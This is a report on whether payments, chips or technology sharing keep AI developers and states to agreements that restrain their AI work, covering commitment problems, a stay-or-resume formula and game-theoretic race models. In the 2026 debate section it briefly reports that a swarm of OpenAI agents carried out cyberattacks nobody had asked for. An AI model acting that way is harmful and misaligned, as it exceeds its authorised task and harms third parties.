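# Do promises of compensation keep AI developers to agreements that restrain them?

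## Paying a developer to hold back: the basic arrangement and where it stands in 2026

Some agreements to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would compensate developers who accept the limits. A company or state agrees not to build something it could build, such as a model above a certain size, and in return another party agrees to provide money, technology or other help. Outside AI, governments pay landowners to leave forest standing and farmers to leave land unplanted, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered help with civil nuclear power to states that renounced nuclear weapons. In AI, such bargains are mainly proposals, although Microsoft for some years accepted limits on its own work towards human-level AI under its contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

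Suppose a developer agrees not to train any more models using over 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. A second party agrees to pay the developer $100 million at the end of each quarter in which it has stayed below this threshold. The developer's promise is a *restraint*, and the developer is the *restrained party*. The second party is the *payer*, and its promise is a *compensation promise*, which economists call a side-payment.

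If the payment due on March 31 arrives in June, that is a *delay*. If some or all of it never arrives, the payer is in *default*, so a payer that only ever sends $60 million of the $100 million due has defaulted on $40 million. *Arrears* are money the developer has earned by holding back but has not yet received. In April the developer cannot tell whether a missing payment is a delay or a default, and it has to decide whether to keep holding back before it finds out.

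The payer may send the money and get no restraint, because the developer trains a large model in secret or gives up only training runs it never planned. The developer may also hold back and not be paid. Payment at the start of the quarter puts the risk on the payer for three months, while payment at the end puts it on the developer. Both losses are hard to repair. The payer can make up a missed instalment later, with interest, but it cannot give back a quarter in which the developer's competitors moved ahead. If the payer discovers a secret training run, it can stop the next instalment, but the developer already has the model.

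The same example shows a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose holding back costs the developer $80 million a quarter in lost business and is worth $150 million to the payer. At a price of $100 million, the developer gains $20 million and the payer gains $50 million. But by March 31 the payer has already had its quarter of restraint, and it can save $100 million by sending nothing. A developer that foresees this would give up a certain $80 million for an uncertain $100 million, so on average it comes out ahead only if the chance of payment is better than four in five. Below that it refuses, and both sides lose the gain. Repeating the deal eases the problem, since a payer that defaults in March can hardly expect restraint in April, but only to the extent that the developer can still resume the activity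 it held back from.

### Kinds of compensation and kinds of payer

Money is the simplest form of compensation. Both sides can count it and divide it into instalments, and a shortfall is obvious. The payer can also stop paying at any time.

Compensation may instead be access to AI models or to the specialised chips that train and run them. A provider can switch off access to a model, or to chips it rents out over the internet, within minutes, but chips already delivered to the restrained party's own data centre stay there. Technical and institutional support is less clearly defined and includes staff training, help with safety research and a seat on a governing body. The two sides may disagree about whether such support has been provided, and therefore about whether the provider has defaulted.

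The payer may be a rival, a government or an international fund. A rival has an immediate interest in the restraint, but it also benefits if the restrained developer grows weaker, which gives it a reason to pay late. Its payments may also be unlawful. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown by competitors as an agreement to restrict output. A government has a larger budget and usually sells no product of its own, but its leaders and priorities change. An international fund can pay out only what its members pay in, so the developer also relies on the members keeping a separate agreement to which it is not a party.

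### AI proposals that include compensation

The broadest body of work concerns international benefit sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use the term for efforts to speed up access to AI's economic and social benefits across borders. Much of this is aid that requires nothing in return. It becomes a promise of compensation when a state that leads in AI makes the benefits conditional on compliance with safety rules. Dennis and colleagues list securing such compliance among the geopolitical motives for sharing. The leading state might, for example, provide subsidised computing power, training for technical staff, cheaper use of advanced models, or a share of the profits through a global fund.

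In a summary of that work, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that sharing benefits could calm a race by reducing what the loser expects to lose. They also describe five obstacles, two of which concern the risk of default. One is that companies may resist giving up profits and states may be reluctant to divert resources, so the benefits may never come. The other is that a recipient that comes to depend on foreign AI gives the supplier leverage, which the supplier may use for reasons unrelated to the restraint. They call for careful programme design but propose no remedy for a recipient that has complied and received nothing.

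One option is a company's commitment to give away profits above some threshold, widely known as the windfall clause. It makes poor compensation for a restraint because the restrained party gives something up now, while the money depends on profits that may come many years later or not at all. If the company never reaches the threshold, the restrained party gets nothing, even though nobody has defaulted. A company that is itself restrained is also less likely to earn those profits. Clare and colleagues describe such commitments as voluntary and specify no penalty for abandoning one.

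LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which Salib (2026) also published in the journal Lawfare in October, describes a much more definite exchange. The restraint is a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to automate the development of better AI, and the compensation is chips. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, but under the deal it would give China access to the world's supply on equal terms with itself.

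Without a deal, China can respond to its shortage of chips by putting resources into better algorithms, using AI to help find them, and hoping for a breakthrough that lets its smaller stock of chips match the larger American one. A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would rule this out. If China accepted the ban while the chip restrictions stayed in place, it would lose its one chance of catching up, and LawAI concludes that this would be strictly worse for China than no deal. The deal therefore has to include chips.

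If an American president signed the deal and then withheld the chips, China would be bound by the ban and still short of chips, so a cautious Chinese government would want the chips first. But once it had them, it could return to RSI research with far more computing power than before, and the United States would have given up the lead that its restrictions protected. This is the commitment problem again, with each side afraid to move first. LawAI accepts that a deal would probably require parity between the two countries, and recommends keeping the restrictions as leverage until there is a deal. It sets no timetable for delivering the chips and no consequence for withholding them.

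The most far-reaching restraint comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers expect AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if it is built with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, so the agreement would forbid new training on a scale developers had already reached when it was proposed. The halt might last decades. In the example above, twenty years of quarterly payments would mean eighty instalments, and the payer could default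 on any of them.

Scher and colleagues write that benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage other countries to join. They introduce these benefits without giving an amount or date, and they describe economic sanctions for states that need a stronger incentive. Compensation has a small role in their reasoning because they expect governments to join mainly out of fear of the technology. If that is right, failure to provide the benefits matters less, since a state that believes superintelligence would kill its population has reason to hold back whether or not anyone pays it. If some states join for the infrastructure, their restraint depends on receiving it.

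The proposal also sets out detailed verification measures. Inspectors would locate AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. These measures protect states against a partner that breaks the restraint, but they do less for a state that has kept the restraint and not received its benefits. That state can usually see easily that a benefit is missing, but it needs a way to respond.

### The 2026 debate on slowing down

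In 2026 the idea of restraining AI development spread from research papers to the leaders of the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Stan mentions no money for those whom the tools might one day restrain.

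Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company they attacked. He proposed three steps:

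- independent evaluators working inside each leading company
- coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress
- coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as possible

The steps do not include compensation. Amodei argued that developers would lose little that needed compensating, because coordinated pacing would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is plausible for companies that are equally advanced and slow down by the same amount, but not for a company that is behind and hoping to catch up.

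The other leaders agreed within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind added their support. None of them is reported to have named a price. Altman said that OpenAI would put off going public that year because it had too much safety work to do, a delay whose cost the company and its investors would bear. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would expose the campaign as a bid for favourable regulation.

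President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On September 29 Trump presented an accord on what he called super intelligence, and six technology executives signed it, including Amodei and Musk. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories accept four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies receive no payment for accepting these checks, and none of the checks limits the speed of development.

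The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* records Amodei's support for restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which LawAI would trade for a ban on RSI. Washington has not settled the matter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls, and treats a middle path as more likely than either.

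In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, setting out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and pacing of the frontier. Payment is again not among them. Nor did he offer the industry legal protection, which would have been another form of compensation. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that companies that follow the new rules should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of care, and that states should stay free in most areas to pass stricter laws.

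Anthropic has also restrained itself. It delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks and undertook, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop further models. No one is paying Anthropic for this, so it runs no risk that a payer will default, and no payer has a claim against it if it changes course. The restraint is also small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The group estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. It estimates about two months for the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei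 wants in law, and considers even that too short. A company can afford a few weeks' delay without compensation, so Anthropic's example is weak evidence that developers would accept years of restraint without pay.

Smaller developers are the most likely to demand payment. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, several of them object that a freeze would preserve the current order. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects that the owner of the strongest model would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a blanket slowdown arranged in private would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing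 power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies shut out in this way can only sell themselves to a dominant firm or close. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down.

Bellamy's complaint has the same structure as LawAI's account of China. During a freeze, a *leader* (a developer that is ahead) keeps its customers and its best model, while a *laggard* (one that is behind) loses its chance to catch up, so an equal limit hurts the laggard more. The complaint is strongest against a freeze that covers all developers. If only the leaders slowed down, as Amodei's focus on frontier companies suggests, the laggards would gain ground and need no compensation until they reached the frontier themselves. The smaller companies that WKAR quotes argued against the freeze itself,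 and none asked for payment. But if a government imposed a freeze anyway, their losses would be the easiest to quantify, and they would be the least able to keep operating while they waited for compensation.

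## When a developer that is not paid has reason to resume

A developer whose payment has not arrived can keep holding back or resume the work it gave up. Landowners in Ecuador faced this choice when their government suspended conservation payments. The better option depends on how much money the developer still expects, what it would lose by holding back for another quarter, and how much it would have to spend to start again.

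### The stay-or-resume formula

Let r be what the developer earns per quarter while it holds back, not counting compensation, and d what it earns per quarter after resuming. The payer has promised s per quarter, and the developer believes each payment will arrive with probability q. To resume, the developer must pay a one-off *restart cost* K for things such as rehiring researchers, renting computing power and redoing outdated work. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, is the value today of a dollar that arrives a quarter from now.

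A fixed sum every quarter, for ever, is worth that sum divided by (1 − δ) today. A developer that holds back for good expects r + q·s each quarter. One that resumes now earns d each quarter but first pays K. Staying is therefore at least as good as resuming when

(r + q·s)/(1 − δ) ≥ d/(1 − δ) − K

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and moving r to the right gives

q·s ≥ (d − r) − (1 − δ)K

The left side is the developer's expected payment. On the right, d − r is the earnings the developer loses in a quarter of restraint, and (1 − δ)K is what it saves by putting off the restart cost for a quarter, much like interest on money not yet spent. The expected payment has to cover the lost earnings minus that saving.

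Suppose that restraint costs the developer $100 million a quarter, the promised payment is $120 million a quarter, and the quarterly discount factor δ is 0.95. With no restart cost, the expected payment must be at least $100 million, so the probability of payment, q, must be at least 100/120, or about 0.83. If restarting costs $500 million, the developer saves $25 million by putting it off for a quarter. The expected payment then needs to be only $75 million, and q can be as low as 0.625. If restarting costs $2 billion, waiting saves $100 million, and the developer stays in the agreement even if it is sure it will never be paid.

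These results depend on how heavily the developer discounts the future. A δ of 0.95 per quarter corresponds to an interest rate of about 23 per cent a year, which might suit a start-up short of cash. At 0.98, or about 8 per cent a year, the saving on a $500 million restart cost falls to $10 million and the required q rises to 0.75. A restart cost deters a patient developer less, because such a developer gives more weight to the extra earnings after resuming.

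Late payment can give a developer reason to resume even when default is impossible. If every $120 million payment arrives a year late and without interest, each is worth about $98 million when the developer earns it. That is too little to keep the developer with no restart cost from resuming. The one with a $500 million restart cost could tolerate payments nine quarters late.

### Learning from missed payments

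The developer does not know q and has to estimate it from the payer's behaviour. It can count the payments made and the payments missed, and use the share made as its estimate. These two counts define a Beta distribution, which represents the developer's belief about q. A developer that starts from Beta(9,1) trusts the payer as if it had already seen nine payments and one miss, so its first estimate is 0.9. Each new miss adds one to the second count. The table shows what happens if the payer misses every payment from the start.

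| Payments missed in a row | Estimated q | Expected payment ($ million) | No restart cost (needs 100) | Restart cost of $500 million (needs 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 108 | stays | stays |
| 1 | 0.82 | 98 | leaves | stays |
| 2 | 0.75 | 90 | – | stays |
| 3 | 0.69 | 83 | – | stays |
| 4 | 0.64 | 77 | – | stays |
| 5 | 0.60 | 72 | – | leaves |

The developer that can restart for free leaves the agreement after one missed payment, while the one that would have to spend $500 million to restart stays for more than a year without receiving any payment.

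A good payment record makes a developer more tolerant of missed payments. If the payer had first made eight payments on time, the developer with no restart cost would stay through two misses and leave after the third. The counts also assume that each quarter's payment is independent of the others, but real misses often share a cause. If a new government has cancelled the programme, later payments will probably be missed too, and the developer should lower its estimate to well below 0.82. If a budget vote has slipped by a month, the developer should barely lower its estimate.

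### Waiting, arrears and rivals

The formula compares leaving now with staying for good, but a developer can also stay for one more quarter and then decide. After one missed payment, the developer with no restart cost has an expected loss of only about $2 million from staying another quarter, and it learns more about the payer. If it could not rejoin the deal after leaving, that information could easily be worth $2 million.

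A restart cost makes waiting more valuable, because the developer cannot recover the money if it regrets resuming. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) studied firms entering and leaving a market whose price moves unpredictably. A firm outside the market should wait until the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on the entry cost, and a firm inside should accept some losses before it leaves. Dixit found substantial inertia even when the entry and exit costs were small. The term (1 − δ)K covers only the interest on the restart cost, so a developer facing real uncertainty would probably stay in the agreement longer than the table indicates.

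Arrears can also discourage a developer from resuming. After five missed payments the payer owes $600 million, and the developer may fear that it will never be paid if it resumes. The developer with the $500 million restart cost then loses about $3 million by waiting another quarter. Waiting would make up that loss if it raised the chance of recovering the arrears by just half a percentage point. This incentive disappears if the payer must settle the arrears whether or not the developer resumes, and it weakens if the debt has grown so large that the payer clearly cannot pay it.

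Competition from rivals mostly gives a developer more reason to resume. If a competitor's new model raised the cost of holding back from $100 million to $125 million a quarter, a developer with no restart cost would leave the agreement even if it were certain to receive its $120 million in compensation.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play competing technology companies in a race, in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately but raised its chance of losing everything if it won. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development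 were then about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses. The results did not support either of the hypotheses they had registered, which concerned the size of the risk and the players' attitudes to risk. No player was paid for holding back, so the experiment gives evidence about how rivals influence players, but not about how people react to a missed payment.

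### Why a developer may stay although unpaid

A developer's business weakens during a long restraint. Its best engineers leave, its code and data become outdated, and its customers sign contracts with competitors. In the formula, d falls or K rises, and either change lowers the payment needed to keep the developer in the agreement.

Suppose the restart cost begins at $500 million and grows by $100 million with every quarter of restraint. After five missed payments it has reached $1 billion, and the developer needs an expected payment of only $50 million to stay. Its estimate of q still gives it an expected payment of $72 million, so it stays, whereas the developer in the table left at this point. After fifteen missed payments the restart cost is $2 billion, and the developer stays even if it expects no payment at all. An outside observer would see almost four years of perfect compliance.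 But the developer is keeping to the restraint even though the bargain has failed, and a payer that understands this has little reason to start paying.

Every quarter of waiting adds $100 million to the restart cost, so a developer that foresees this decay should leave early if it is going to leave at all, perhaps at the first missed payment, or refuse the deal at the start. Decay is therefore most likely to trap a developer that trusted the payer or did not foresee how quickly its position would weaken.

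Earnings under restraint can also decay as an ageing product loses customers, and if r falls faster than d, the developer has more reason to resume. The restart cost may shrink too if competitors publish methods that make it cheaper to catch up.

A developer may also hold back without being paid because restraint is in its own interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Nobody pays anyone to slow down, and a firm that has paused can resume at no cost.

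The outcome depends on how large the risk is compared with the gains from progress. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, and lasting joint restraint from a level start is impossible.
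- Between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and all-out racing cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, restraint can be a *self-enforcing agreement*, which each side keeps without a court because breaking it would leave that side worse off. Each firm holds back as long as the other does, and after a breach both race forever. Patience and faster safety research make this easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can gain a lead before its rival responds. On this account, compensation matters most to developers that think the danger is small, and those developers are also the most likely to leave the agreement when they are not paid.

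In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can never resume once they stop, which is equivalent to an infinite restart cost. They found that both firms may race on until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or doubts that it ever will. A high restart cost therefore keeps a developer from leaving an agreement but also makes it more reluctant to enter one.

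*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states that race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) even though each expects to lose by racing. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this model because they don't change the payoffs. Compensation would change them, but only once it was paid, so if the payer defaults, the deal is no stronger than a voluntary pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's account of pacing, however, a pause can hold with unchanged payoffs if each firm can see what the other is doing and expects the other to retaliate if it breaks the pause.

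### Rewards, penalties and commitments in models of AI races

Han and several co-authors have compared rewards with penalties in models of AI races, which are idealised games and not observations of firms. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race from the experiment above, and write in *Humans Are More Diverse* that it "does not model a real AI company in full".

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers over many rounds, with a large prize at the end. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them and moves v times as fast. A winner that ignored the precautions loses everything with probability p. The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy strategies that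 have earned more, rather than calculate the best one.

Two developers that ignore precautions reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both would therefore be better off with safe development once p exceeds 1 − 1/v. But a developer that ignores precautions also beats a safe rival to the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour keeps spreading until p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour spreads when p is between 0.33 and 0.78, even though the developers would collectively be better off with safe development.

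Han and colleagues then let safe developers penalize or reward others. A penalty slows down a developer that ignored precautions, while a reward speeds up one that followed them, for instance through *technology sharing*, which is compensation in the form of knowledge or technology that the leader already has. A developer that gives a penalty or reward also loses some of its own speed.

Penalties reduced unsafe development in the middle range even when the punisher lost as much speed as the target. Rewards helped only when the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. If the recipient gains 3 units of speed and the giver loses 1.5, developers that reward each other can displace unsafe ones at any p above 0.44. Without rewards, safe developers need a p of 0.78. At low levels of risk, where fast development was best for everyone, strong penalties suppressed it, but rewards did not. Han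 and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high.

Rewards are hard to sustain because a safe developer that accepts them and gives none always does better than one that gives them. Safe developers that give no rewards replace the rewarders, unsafe developers then replace those safe developers, and the cycle begins again. Rewarders stay rare, although their brief appearances help safe behaviour to spread. No developer in the model promises a reward in advance, so none can default on one, but the result suggests the same problem, because each developer would rather have somebody else pay the compensation.

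Rewarding developers with extra speed would also undo part of the restraint under a pause or a cap on capability, though it does no harm in a model where the danger comes from skipping precautions. The chips in LawAI's proposed deal with China carry this risk, since they would speed up whatever development the deal still allowed.

Rewards can fail in a different way when they go to the regulators who check on developers. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market of private regulators and warned against paying them only for catching unsafe behaviour. AI companies would probably learn to adjust their conduct to the regulators' effort, and the regulators would then have little reason to look for better methods.

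Commitments can avoid the harm that penalties do when risk is low. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers in the same race may promise each other to follow precautions. The promise binds only if both make it. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down, while a developer that never promised faces no penalty.

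When developers can penalize each other, five strategies compete. Two kinds of developer commit and keep their word, and one of these also punishes partners that cheat. Both develop unsafely if the other side refuses to commit. A third kind commits in order to cheat. The last two don't commit, and one develops safely while the other develops unsafely. At low risk, developers that were openly unsafe prevailed, which was best for the population. Over part of the middle range of risk, committed developers that punish cheats took over, and at higher risk most developers were safe without any commitment. Cheats survived where punishing them was inefficient, for example where it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

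This model has no payer, and its sanctions protect developers against a partner that breaks a restraint. A developer that has not been paid can punish the payer by resuming, which hurts most if the payer is a rival or fears what the developer might build. If restarting is expensive, so is this punishment, and cheats survived in the model when punishment was expensive.

### The windfall-clause model

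Han and colleagues considered their commitments easier to set up than a windfall clause, because ordinary contracts would be enough. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examined whether firms would want to adopt a windfall clause and keep to it. They built on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each firm has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

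How recklessly firms race depends on their enmity, which measures how bad a rival's victory seems to them compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's victory seems half as bad as a disaster. If the leading firm's capability exceeds the next firm's by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore tends to choose less safety when its lead is narrower or the enmity is greater.

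Under the clause, the winner gives a share of its profits to good causes. Firms value these donations less than their own profits, and donation enmity measures how much less. The clause narrows the gap between the value of winning and the value of losing. If the winner must give away all its profits, the gap closes and the leader has no reason to cut safety.

Bova and colleagues took as their base case two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Without a clause, their formulas give a 23 per cent risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm, where 1 is the value of a safe victory. A full pledge removes the risk and leaves each firm with 1 minus its donation enmity, so both gain by joining if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. This limit rises when there are more firms, when they are more evenly matched or when enmity is greater, so the clause is most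 attractive in the most dangerous races. It takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can gain the added safety without signing.

The paper also concludes that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, because they could usually still find a clause that suited them all. This is less reassuring if firms have already made a full pledge. At a donation enmity of 0.4, the pledge leaves the leader, the firm most likely to owe the money, with 0.6. The leader would therefore prefer no clause whenever it would otherwise have chosen a safety level above 0.6, which happens in about 72 per cent of races in the base case.

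In the model, the winner also always honours its pledge. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such profits might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. A developer that had accepted a restraint in return for a share of the windfall would learn that the pledge was broken only after the race was over, when resuming could no longer help it.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum post, disputes another assumption, that the winner and the losers value the donations equally. If the winner's management chooses the causes, a rival chief executive may think the clause gives a competitor trillions of dollars to spend on its own priorities, and may race harder to prevent that. The post suggests specifying the beneficiaries in advance. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research review, says it is still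 an open question when sharing profits or benefits would reduce competitive pressure in practice.

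## Why the payer may stop paying

A developer that holds back for years may find it slower and more expensive to resume, and the payer can see this. While the developer can still resume quickly, a missed payment would soon bring back the activity the payer wants to prevent. Once the developer can't, the payer can stop paying and still benefit from the restraint. This risk is greatest when the payer is a rival that keeps developing, because its lead then grows with each quarter of restraint.

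Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled this problem mathematically in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civil nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. The paper is a working draft from July 2022, marked preliminary, and its public page at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists no journal version.

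### The Stafford–Trager model

Two states, a leader and a laggard, accumulate discoveries in AI. The leader begins G discoveries ahead. Somewhere beyond its present knowledge lies transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, but neither state knows how many discoveries away it is. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It also causes an accident with probability φ, and an accident costs both states λ.
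3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew turns out to be transformative AI with probability θ.
4. If the race is not over, the state that is ahead hands over as much of its extra knowledge as it likes, or none.

A discovery earns the leader α in every later period if only the leader knows it, and earns each state α/2 if both do. After the race, the winner gains τ per period and the loser loses κ. Both states discount the next period by δ. Knowledge that the leader hands over carries no risk of accident, because the leader has already tested it.

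Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays at G. The leader need not share anything in return for the last discovery, transformative AI itself. If the leader makes any other discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, the deal ends permanently and the states race as they would have without it. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. No court enforces the deal, so only the prospect of a race keeps the two sides to it.

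Under the deal, the leader is certain to win. The laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both states have fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

### A worked example

Stafford and Trager set δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, with expected harm from accidents (λφ) of 0.25. With these values, research produces a discovery in two periods out of five, one new discovery in ten is transformative AI, and losing the race hurts four times as much as winning helps.

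With these values, the model gives the payoffs below. They are in units of the cost of one period of research and exclude income from discoveries that the states already have.

| Gap | Laggard's payoff from the deal | Laggard's payoff from racing | Leader's loss if a race starts | Leader's gain from withholding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 8.6 | laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 | deal holds |
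| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.1 | 8.6 | leader withholds |

The laggard's payoff from the deal is negative because it knows it will lose the race for transformative AI. It still does better to accept the deal if the gap is 2 or more, but prefers racing at a gap of 1 because it has a good enough chance of overtaking.

The leader is tempted to stop sharing just after it makes a discovery. If it shares nothing, it keeps one more discovery to itself, which is worth an extra 0.45 per period forever, or about 8.6 in present value. It then faces a race, but this worries the leader less the further ahead it is. At a gap of 3 or more, it prefers to withhold. The agreement suits both sides only when the gap is 2.

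If κ falls to 1, no gap sustains the deal. The laggard accepts it even at a gap of 1, since losing would hurt it much less. But losing would also hurt the leader less, and a race from that gap would leave it only 7.4 worse off, so it withholds payment. Higher stakes make this deal easier to sustain because the leader would lose more if it were overtaken.

A restrained party can expect compensation only while the payer still has reason to fear it. Stafford and Trager call the need for a gap between leader and laggard that is neither too small nor too large the Goldilocks effect. They find it when discoveries come quickly, any one of them is unlikely to be transformative AI, the stakes of the race are high and the ordinary benefits of AI (α) lie in a middle range. When the ordinary benefits are smaller, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up research without a deal, so the leader has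 no reason to compensate it. But if accidents are seriously harmful, the leader may keep sharing with a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting. When the ordinary benefits are very large, no gap prevents a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a companion draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), similarly finds that a laggard with little capability leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up.

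### Money against technology sharing

Suppose the leader pays the laggard in cash and keeps its discoveries to itself. The leader continues to make discoveries while the laggard makes none, so the gap widens. Suppose also that a laggard ten discoveries behind would give up racing even without payment. Once the gap reaches ten, the leader can stop paying and the laggard still won't race.

When the gap reaches nine, the laggard knows that the next discovery will end its payments, so it does better to race while it still has some chance. At eight, the leader foresees that the laggard will soon resume racing no matter how much it is paid, so the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this too, and resumes racing at seven. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step back to the start, so the two sides never make the deal.

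When the discovery rate ν is 0.4, the leader makes a discovery every two and a half periods on average, so a laggard near the end of its payments has little left to collect. When ν is 0.02, the average wait is 50 periods, and the laggard may be content to collect payments for that long. Stafford and Trager found that when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off, cash deals break down while technology sharing survives.

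If the payer hands over the whole sum in advance, the laggard can break the agreement instead. A laggard that has received $2 billion on signing can resume research the next day and keep the money. Stafford and Trager conclude that lump sums work only where some authority can enforce the contract.

Technology sharing avoids the unravelling if the leader hands over knowledge gradually, because the gap between leader and laggard then stays the same. The laggard is as dangerous in the fiftieth period as in the first, so the leader has the same reason to keep its side of the deal. The chips in LawAI's proposed deal with China are also technology, but one large delivery of them would be closer to a lump sum.

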